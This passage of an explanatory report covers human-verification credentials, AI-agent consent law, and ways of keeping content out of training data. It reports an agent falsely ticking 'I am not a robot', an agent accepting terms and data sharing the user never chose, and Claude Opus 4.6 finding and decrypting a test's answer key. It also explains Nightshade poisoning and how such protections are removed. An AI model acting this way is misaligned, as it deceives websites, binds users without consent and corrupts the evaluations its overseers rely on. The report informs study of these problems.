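| Website checks the signature | 14³ | 5, the original token |

The issuer saw only 7 and 28. When the phone later gives a website the token 5 and the signature 14, the issuer can't link them to that phone, because a different token with a different disguise could also have produced the 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

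Private Access Tokens build on a standard called Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare has supported since 2019. Cloudflare now handles billions of such tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Even with the tokens, cookies, timing or an IP address can still connect two visits. Nobody can cancel tokens selectively, so if a phone receives 100 and starts misbehaving after using two, the other 98 remain valid.

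Ousat and colleagues recommend attestation because a browser's history is easier to copy than a phone's hardware. To run 10,000 attested devices, an attacker needs 10,000 real ones, or has to spread the requests thinly over fewer. But attestation doesn't show that a person is using the phone. Software can operate it, and a growing number of people will want it to.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes digital credentials that let people show online services that they are real people without disclosing any personal information. The credentials rely on the fact that AI can't appear in person as a human being or forge modern cryptography. Better models don't change either limit, so the credentials don't depend on people perceiving something that models can't.

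The proposal has two main requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. These seem to conflict, because a website must notice when the same person signs up twice without knowing who that person is. One way to do both is this:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, by visiting an office or showing a passport, for example. The issuer checks that this person hasn't enrolled before.
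2. The person's phone creates a secret number s, and the issuer signs it blindly, as in the example above.
3. To join a website, the phone calculates a pseudonym F(s, website), where F is a function that nobody can run backwards.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that an issuer signed the number behind the pseudonym but reveals nothing else about it.

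The calculation always gives the same pseudonym on the same website, so the website can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. On another website, the calculation gives a pseudonym with no visible connection to the first. The issuer never saw s, so it can't calculate the pseudonyms.

If someone loses their phone and the issuer signs a new secret number, that person gets new pseudonyms everywhere, so anyone with a ban could escape it by reporting a loss. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep some record of old credentials or make them expire often. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that how much information the issuer must store depends on how it handles recovery.

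A holder can also lend the credential, or sign up in person and then let a model run the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a website lets people use a credential without limit, much as solving services appeared for CAPTCHAs. They propose expiry dates and repeated checks to reduce this. A strict limit on accounts helps more. One worker at a solving service can open thousands of accounts, but if each credential allows only one account, a bot operator who wants 10,000 accounts has to find and pay 10,000 willing people. The limit wouldn't stop a fraudster from having a model run a single dating profile.

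### World ID

The best-known system in use is World ID, from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that a metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and haven't registered before. Since 18 October 2026, companies that use Zoom have been able to ask meeting participants for a World ID to guard against deepfakes. Tinder and the signature service DocuSign also support it.

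World has grown far more slowly than planned. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, set out to verify a billion people. By April 2026 its Orbs had verified nearly 18 million, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). That is less than 2% of the goal and about 0.2% of the world's population. The same article reports that the company began laying off staff in June. In October the World ID app became available in more than 150 countries, but proving that one is human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). App downloads will therefore be a poor measure of how many people World has verified.

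The customer list is not very strong evidence of demand either. Torpey found that some of the first financial firms to try the Zoom service had also bought World's digital currency, either themselves or through their cryptocurrency arms. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that such currencies create complicated financial relationships between issuers and the people who hold their credentials.

Several governments have temporarily banned the scans or opened investigations. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, after complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw their consent. In January 2025, Brazil's authority prohibited payments for scans because offering money can undermine free consent. These objections concern enrolment, so cryptography that protects people afterwards doesn't resolve them. People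 also can't replace an iris after a leak, as they can a password.

Instead of scanning irises, a government could issue a credential to everyone with a tax number and still be unable to track how people use it. This would reach far more people than the Orb has, but about 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents.

### Signed requests from bots

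All these methods try to keep automation out, but many people now use it for ordinary errands. In early 2026, Google began offering paying customers in the United States an agent that handles tasks in the Chrome browser. Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, argues that shops' defences increasingly block real customers who send an agent to buy something. Worley works for SEON, which sells fraud prevention, and so has an interest in the argument. But it fits what Cloudflare wrote in April 2026, that website owners want to know whether a visitor will commit fraud, overload the server or take content without giving anything back, and rarely care whether a person is present.

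Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator identify itself to websites. The operator publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with a matching private key that the operator keeps secret. The website uses the public key to check the signature. Any bot can put "Googlebot" in the line of a request that names the browser, but it can't produce Google's signature without Google's private key. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms.

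When a request has a valid signature, the website can check who is responsible for it instead of whether it came from a person. The website can then let one operator's agents in, limit another's to ten requests a minute, and send complaints to a known address. Stronger models don't weaken the check, because the operator isn't trying to pass as human. The signature doesn't settle whether an agent can accept a website's terms for its user.

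A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show that the agent will behave well, and it identifies the operator rather than the customer who gave the instructions. Dishonest operators can leave their bots unsigned and try to pass them off as people, so the system makes it easier to admit good bots but does little to catch bad ones. The more websites block unsigned automation, the harder it becomes for a hobbyist or a small company to run an agent. Researchers who study websites with automated browsers face a related problem, which *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) examines.

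Adler and colleagues suggest that people use personhood credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person, without revealing who. A marketplace could then ban the owner of an agent that cheats, and that person couldn't return with another agent. World is developing similar checks for AI agents. But if an agent causes serious damage, a victim may need the owner's name to sue, and an anonymous credential is designed not to reveal it.

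### Who gets shut out, and who decides

Cloudflare describes control of access to the web as a choice of two properties out of three: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. No widely used system has all three. The web has mostly been decentralized and anonymous, so a banned visitor can return under a new name. Personhood credentials would make visitors accountable while keeping them anonymous, but somebody would have to decide who may issue the credentials.

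Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, which would reduce the power of each. But if a website accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts, and a careless issuer can let in many more. As with audio CAPTCHAs, the website would be only as safe as its weakest option. Large websites would probably respond by accepting only a few well-known issuers, which would bring back the dependence on a few companies.

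A rule that admits only attested devices excludes people with old phones, and one that requires an Apple or Google account excludes people who avoid both companies. Disabled people may be unable to complete an eye scan, just as blind readers can't use a disguised font. Cloudflare proposes judging any new system by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device, browser or operating system and get access to the web. The company sells bot protection and issues tokens itself, so it isn't neutral, but the test is a good one. Attestation by a handful of manufacturers fails it if websites make attestation compulsory. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (June 2026) reported that Cloudflare was developing a protocol with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify and planned to submit it as a standard. An open standard would let other companies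 take part, though websites would still choose whose tokens to accept.

The benefits justify these drawbacks only for some uses. An online consultation, a free trial or a sale of scarce concert tickets needs a limit per person, and no puzzle can enforce one against an attacker who hires people to solve it. For these uses, an optional credential from one of several issuers looks better than a copy of a passport, which reveals far more. Reading a news article needs no such limit. A website worried about its server costs can restrict the number of requests. If it demands proof of personhood instead, it turns away nearly everyone who hasn't enrolled, and anyone who has can still pass the article to a model.

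## What happens to consent when software can click "I agree"?

In July 2025, a Reddit user had ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI feature that operates its own web browser, use a website to convert a video. The agent pasted in the link, ticked Cloudflare's box to confirm that it was human, passed the check and clicked Convert. Cloudflare's background checks had already let it through, so it didn't face a picture puzzle, Edwards reported on 28 July in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification test*.

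This click did little damage, even though the statement beside the box was false, because the user wanted the video converted and got it. But the same agent could just as easily have clicked "I agree". According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the agent needs the user's permission before doing anything with real consequences, such as making a purchase. Accepting terms or allowing data sharing can be harder to recognize as consequential than a purchase, because it can look like one more step towards finishing the task.

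### Presence, notice and intent

Websites have treated a click on "I agree" as evidence that a person was at the screen, saw the terms, and meant to accept them. A human-only channel could help with the first. If a website displayed a code that no model could read, a correct answer would show that a person had been involved, though that person might be a hired solver who did not know the customer.

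Such a channel could also provide a little evidence that a person saw the terms. For example, a website could disguise the total price and ask the user to type it. That would show only that a person had read the price, not the rest of the contract. Disguising the whole contract would be worse, because people couldn't search it, translate it, listen to it through a screen reader or ask a model to explain it.

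A channel that only people can read cannot show that someone meant to agree, because reading a sentence is different from accepting it. Someone hired to solve the code reads it without wanting the contract, while a person who sends an agent to buy a ticket wants the contract but may have read none of it.

Clicking "I agree" was poor evidence of reading long before agents could do it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent missed the clause. The privacy policy and terms would have taken about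 46 minutes to read, so someone who used five such websites to plan a trip would need nearly four hours. An agent can read the whole text, but that helps the user only if the agent reports what matters.

### Consent to data use and consent to a contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4 as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A company that relies on consent must also be able to show that the person gave it.

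The definition doesn't mention software that acts for someone. Giving an agent its instructions might count as the affirmative action, but someone who says "book me a flight" doesn't yet know which companies will ask for their data, or why, so that consent is hardly specific or informed. If the agent's developer has set it to accept every request, the setting works much like a pre-ticked box. A standing instruction such as "allow visitor statistics, refuse advertising" is closer to consent, because the person has at least chosen the purposes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept choices that people's software sends automatically.

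US contract law is much more open to agents. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. West Virginia's version of the relevant section, *Automated transaction*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms. It also allows an agent to form a contract with an individual.

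The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting or answering a transaction without an individual's review at the time (text from OpenJurist), which describes a browser agent well. Courts can't reject a contract solely because such an agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish points out that the statute doesn't specify when an action is attributable.

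Both laws also define an electronic signature by the signer's intent, and NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent* stresses that a click without intent to agree doesn't qualify. UETA's drafters wrote in their official comments that a machine's programming and use supply the intent. That reasoning works well for a program that reorders parts when stock runs low, since its owner chose the rule. It is less convincing for a model that chooses among hundreds of offers, or that follows instructions a dishonest seller has hidden in a web page.

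There is a reasonable case for holding users to their agents' choices anyway, because the user chose the tool and benefits from it, and the seller can't see what instructions the user gave it. But the user carries more of the risk. UETA lets individuals cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. It has no matching rule for people whose own agent makes the mistake, so they have to rely on the general law of mistake.

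US courts don't usually ask whether a customer read the terms. The law firm Troutman (2021) describes decisions that depended on whether the website gave adequate notice, and says courts have generally rejected the excuse that the terms were unreadable on a phone screen. In *Kauders v. Uber* (2021), however, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce Uber's terms because the app hadn't drawn enough attention to them, and observed that a click lacks the "solemnity" of signing a document. If only a software agent sees the notice, a court would have to decide whether that counts as notice to the user.

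### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals ruling on agents of this kind concerned shopping. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can find and buy goods through the user's Amazon account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was hiding this activity and breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays during the appeal prevented it from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

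On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one accessing Amazon. That left Perplexity and the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

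The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) emphasizes that communications went through the user's computer. ChatGPT agent, as released in July 2025, used a browser on a virtual machine run by OpenAI, so a court might decide a case about it differently. The Ninth Circuit also didn't consider whether users are bound by terms the assistant accepts. Treating the assistant as the user's tool suggests that they are, but the court was interpreting "access" in a hacking law. Smith also wrote that the opinion did not establish a new legal regime for AI agents.

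In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, over what Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) describes as security, privacy and transparency concerns. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The block and the complaint both rely on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

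Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that the agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Most of those customers probably never read the conditions, though US courts may well enforce them if customers had adequate notice. Amazon's position would be more awkward if an agent had opened the account, because Amazon would have to argue that an agent's click can commit a customer to a ban on unauthorized agents.

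### An agent books a trip

Suppose a traveller in France tells an agent, "Get me to Lisbon on Friday and back on Monday for under €600." The agent books the trip on an American travel website in six steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What the traveller had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | Clicks "Accept all" to clear the page | Nothing about cookies |
| New account | Accepts the terms of use | Using a travel website, but no particular terms |
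| Fare | Chooses a non-refundable ticket for €410 | Any suitable ticket under €600 |
| Passenger details | Enters a name and passport number | Giving the airline what it needs |
| Partner offers | Ticks a box to share the details with hotels | Nothing about hotels |
| Payment | Asks the traveller, then pays | Paying €410 for this flight |

The cookie and hotel clicks are probably not valid consent under the GDPR, since the traveller knew nothing about either request. But the website's records would look the same as if the traveller had clicked. The passport number is different because the GDPR lets a company use data without separate consent if it needs the data to carry out a contract.

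Under the US rules, the ticket would probably be binding, because it fits the instruction and the rules don't require anyone to have reviewed the agent's choice. If the traveller later needs a refund, their complaint is about the agent, which should have asked. It is less certain that the terms of use are binding, but a traveller who learns of them may accept them by taking the flight anyway.

Approving the payment doesn't make the earlier data consents valid. The GDPR requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters, and the traveller saw only a flight and a price. If the agent also booked a seat for a colleague and ticked the hotel box for them, the traveller's approval wouldn't count as the colleague's consent, because one adult can't normally consent to the use of another's data without authority.

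A CAPTCHA at the start of the booking would not have helped. The traveller could have solved it, handed the browser back to the agent, and learned nothing about the cookies, the refund rules or the hotels.

### Limits, confirmations and signed mandates

Settling in advance what the agent may accept would help more. The traveller could set a maximum price, require refundable tickets, and tell the agent to refuse all optional data sharing. Refusals are the easiest part to delegate, because a person doesn't need to be well informed to keep their data private. California already requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends automatically to tell websites not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought partly over its failure to respond to the signal.

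Limits don't help much if only the agent has them. A website owner who doesn't know about the €600 ceiling can reasonably rely on a purchase at €700. If the agent sends the limits with the booking, the owner can check them and has a much weaker claim after ignoring them.

For decisions the traveller wants to make personally, the agent can request confirmation on a separate device. EU payment rules already require something similar for most online payments. The payer sees the amount and recipient, and the resulting code works only for those. An agent that changed €410 to €510 would need a new approval. If the phone also requires a fingerprint, software that controls the browser can't supply the approval. The protection comes from the phone's secret key and the fingerprint check, so a model's ability to read the screen doesn't weaken it.

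People may still approve without looking. In 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. But people don't approve everything, and design affects how often they do. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. One likely reason is that Firefox saved earlier exceptions and so showed fewer repeat warnings. An agent that asks for approval at all six steps of a booking would probably train its user to tap "yes". It would do better to refuse the optional requests on its own and ask once, about the non-refundable fare and the price.

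A signed payment mandate records what the user approved. Google announced one version, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A user who is present signs the exact contents and price of the basket. A user who will be away signs conditions beforehand, such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent can buy only what meets them. The seller and the payment company can check the signature.

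The signature shows that someone with the user's key approved those details, but not that they read them carefully. It covers only the purchase, not the cookie banner, the terms of use or the hotel box. An agent could keep a signed copy of everything it accepted at those steps, including the version of the terms it saw. The traveller could then find the hotel consent and withdraw it, which the GDPR allows at any time, although the hotels might already have used the data.

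## Can content be kept out of training data?

Withdrawing consent is especially hard once a developer has trained a model on a text, because the text has slightly changed the numbers inside the model and deleting a file would not undo that. People who object to training therefore try to keep their work out of the training data from the start.

Artists and authors want to keep their work out of training data because models trained on it can compete with them. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,200 people, most of them professional artists. Ninety-seven percent expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 53% of those who posted art online had removed some of it or expected to. Many objected mainly to the lack of permission and payment.

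People who write tests for AI models worry that the questions and answers will end up in training data, because a high score may then show only that the model memorized them. Some safety researchers also fear that models learn how to behave from what people write about AI, including stories and papers in which AI systems deceive their makers.

### Why disguised text is a poor tool

When Eric Lu made Ghost Font, he was concerned about bots harvesting content without permission, Creative Bloq reports. But as with altered photos, a developer can store a disguised page and process it again before a later training run, once a better model or filter exists.

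The developer also needs only one clean copy. Suppose 5,000 people read a disguised essay and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the plain text. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

Simpler tricks are even easier to undo. The Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable* describes replacing letters with lookalikes and inserting invisible characters between letters, but a short program can reverse both changes before training. Lookalikes also make a work harder to find through search engines, which most authors don't want.

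Disguised text may still stay out of a training set because nobody bothers to decode it. A developer who collects trillions of words loses almost nothing by skipping one blog that looks like gibberish. This protection lasts only while decoding the text takes more effort than the text is worth, so it is weakest for the writing that developers want most.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have tried a subtler approach, in which a model can see the picture but learns the wrong thing from it. Glaze protects an artist's style. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can take a public image generator and train it further on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures, which took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card in 2023. Glaze interferes with this extra training:

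1. It makes a version of the artwork x in a very different style. Call this version y.
2. It uses a feature extractor Φ, the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it.
3. It searches for a small change δ that makes the numbers for the altered artwork resemble those for y.

In symbols, it looks for the δ that minimizes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(y)‖²

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. The artist posts x + δ, which looks almost the same as the original. A generator that trains on such pictures associates the artist with the other style and imitates that one instead.

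In tests by Shan and colleagues, 93% of the artists surveyed rated Glaze's protection as successful. The figure was still 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's online work was protected. Success stayed above 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried, though they doubted that Glaze would be future-proof.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is designed to damage the generator itself. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed that even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dragon" appeared in only 0.049% of the captions, or about 290,000. To attack the word "car", Nightshade slightly alters a correctly captioned photo of a car so that the model's feature extractor registers something like a cow. Fifty such images were usually enough to make Stable Diffusion SDXL, a leading generator of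 2023, draw cows when asked for cars.

Fifty Nightshade images can outweigh so many ordinary ones because they all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary photos of cars differ in angle, background and caption, so their effects partly cancel out. The damage also spread to related words, and after attacks on 250 different prompts the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything.

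Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade to deter companies from ignoring artists' requests not to copy their work. If a company detected and discarded the altered images, the artists would still keep their work out of its training data. The plan fails if the company can detect the images, repair them and train on them.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that these alterations can be detected and removed. Glaze and Nightshade are public, so the researchers could make as many altered images as they needed and train a network to recognize the alterations. Given a new picture, LightShed estimates the change δ and subtracts it. In tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, flagged no clean ones, and removed the alterations effectively. It also worked against Glaze and other tools. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according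 to the University of Cambridge.

An attacker may not need a special program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, removed six kinds of protection more effectively than specialized attacks did. A stronger version of Glaze, like a stronger version of Fawkes, can't protect pictures that people have already posted.

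### Asking crawlers to stay away

A company could just as easily use LightShed to find and discard protected pictures. Its choice depends on whether it wants to respect the artist's wishes, which a website can state more directly in a file called robots.txt. This file names crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, and lists the parts of the site each one should avoid. The largest AI companies now use separate crawler names for separate purposes, so a website can ask to appear in AI search results but not in training data.

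| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | – |
| Indexing pages for search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
| Loading one page for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |

Some kinds of website use the file this way more than others. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026. Startups mostly want publicity, and only 18 of these (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, while 467 didn't mention AI crawlers at all. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of popular websites blocked AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% asked all bots to stay away.

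A crawler can ignore robots.txt. TollBit, which sells tools for charging bots, has published the most figures on how often this happens. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13.26% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the figure was 30%, according to Digiday.

Many of those requests were unrelated to training. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs* (2026) reports TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 on bots that load a page to answer one user's question. OpenAI and Perplexity argue that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey the file. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it in robots.txt. So did ByteDance's Bytespider, which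 Mehri and colleagues class as a training crawler.

TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that requests fail, and its count treats every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the company's stated policy. But the count misses bots that give false names. Mehri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers put different robots.txt files on their own servers. Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the instructions became stricter.

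The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a clearer way to state such wishes. Under its draft, a website could publish "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search. If two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies. Allowing search would still let a search company train models on the text if it used them only for search.

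Progress has been slow. According to notes from an IETF meeting, an earlier attempt to approve the drafts ended without consensus, and the group then cut them back to the least contentious terms. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target. On 19 August, Keller and Thomson (2026) still marked the central sections of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* as lacking consensus. They also state that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that a recipient can choose whether to follow them.

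### Blocking, payment and logins

A website can block crawlers without their cooperation. Many websites route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which can refuse a request before it reaches the website's server. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that all Cloudflare customers could separately block bots used for search, for training, and for acting on a user's behalf. From 15 September, websites new to Cloudflare would block training bots and bots acting for users by default on pages with advertisements. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its defaults can affect many websites.

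Googlebot collects pages for both search and training. A website owner can use robots.txt to ask Google not to use the site's pages for some AI purposes while still appearing in search, but blocking Googlebot outright stops it from collecting pages for either purpose. Under Cloudflare's new rules, customers who block training also block Googlebot unless they opt out. Even blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt seems to reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that did this lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

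Cloudflare also opened a marketplace in July 2025 where crawlers pay websites for each page, and a year later it moved towards paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer, according to PPC Land. The newer scheme suits search better than training, because it is easy to identify the pages a search tool has just retrieved but hard to tell which training texts shaped a sentence. Payment addresses the complaint that many artists made in the Glaze survey, at least for publishers with enough traffic to earn anything.

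Network blocking works only on bots that the network recognizes, so it has the detection problems described earlier. A login is stronger because each visitor needs an account, which the website can close or limit to a certain number of pages. But the website loses most of its casual readers and search traffic, and any subscriber can still copy an article or open it in a browser that an AI agent controls. A login may suit a writer with a few hundred paying readers, but it makes little sense for someone who publishes in order to be found.

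Neither barrier affects copies made earlier. A site that began blocking GPTBot in 2026 may have ten years of articles in old web archives, on other people's blogs, and in datasets that developers downloaded long ago.

### Legal opt-outs have to be readable

European law gives more force to a request to keep content out of training data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holders opt out. For works on the open web, the opt-out should be machine-readable, which conflicts with hiding it from machines.

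The main German case on this point concerns LAION, a non-profit association that published a dataset for training image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for copying one of his pictures from a website whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated use. In 2024 the first court to hear the case indicated that such a notice could count as machine-readable, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

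The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg took a narrower view on 10 December 2025. It ruled for LAION because non-commercial researchers have a separate exception with no opt-out. Its test for machine-readability was whether a machine could both perceive and interpret the notice, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*. The court found that Kneschke hadn't shown that a machine could do this in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

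Language models now read website terms easily, so a court probably would not reach the same conclusion about copying done in 2025, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2*. On this reasoning, as models get better at reading, disguising text becomes less effective and a plain-language opt-out gains legal force. An opt-out notice in Decoy Font would offer the least legal protection, because a developer could argue that no crawler could read it. An author could disguise the article and leave the notice in plain text, but the legal protection would then come from the notice rather than the disguise.

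The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting valid opt-outs, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's highest court has not yet settled how the exception applies to language models. Its first case on generative AI is Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General, whose advice to the court isn't binding, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the court decline to answer the questions on training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them.

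Szpunar analysed training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on the basis that it involves copying protected works and that the general limits on copyright exceptions don't require a narrower reading of the data-mining exception. If the court agrees, opting out will matter more, since developers could otherwise rely on that exception.

The opinion is less favourable to Google on live retrieval. According to the summary in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights if its answer lets readers skip the article, or if it got past a paywall to obtain the article. A login could therefore give publishers a legal advantage as well as a practical one, but neither would stop a model from learning the news from another source, since anyone is free to repeat facts.

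### Keeping test questions out

Makers of test sets have an easier problem than authors, because most developers also want honest scores. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* repeats an observer's comparison of training on test data to showing students an exam's questions and answers beforehand, which raises their scores without teaching them anything.

The mildest remedy is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, put one in every test file and asked people to include it when they discussed the questions. A developer can search the training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, the string was meant to discourage training on the tests and make them easier to avoid.

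The string also helps people detect when text containing it has been used for training. It is random, so a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on something containing it. Users got Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, to recite BIG-bench's string, so the models' developers had evidently not removed every document that contained it. This doesn't prove that the models saw the benchmark's questions, because the string also appears in discussions of canary strings.

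Canary strings fail whenever someone copies a question without the string. A developer can catch such copies by searching the training data for the questions themselves, as Google reportedly does. But the developer needs a list of the tests to protect, and the search can miss a translation or a paraphrase.

Encryption prevents accidental copying more reliably. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, came in a password-protected archive with the password published beside it. Any person can open the archive, but an ordinary crawler collects only unreadable data. The scheme works only if the reader won't make the effort to decrypt the data, and AI agents increasingly will. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and wrote code to decrypt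 them. It could do this because the key was public, and it would have failed if the test's makers had kept the key secret.

Private questions offer the best protection, and they have shown how much public ones can leak. In 2024 the data company Scale AI wrote 1,205 new school mathematics questions to match GSM8K, a popular public test, and kept them private. Some models in the Phi and Mistral families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions than on GSM8K. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, showed little drop. The comparison measures how much a model's public score overstates its ability, though it can't show exactly what the model saw in training.

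A private test can leak through anyone who handles it. Testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model, though they can withhold the answers. A developer that funds a test may see more of it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath test, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Epoch AI relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them, and kept a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, so many test makers publish some questions and keep the rest private.

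### Should models read about AI safety?

The case for keeping safety writing out of training data is that doing so might prevent what researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. A language model first learns to predict text, and some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. If the model then has to act as an AI assistant, it may base its behavior on those descriptions.

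Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which cut the main training data by 9.3%. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

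The researchers then gave each model two sets of short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. The first set came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. The second came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

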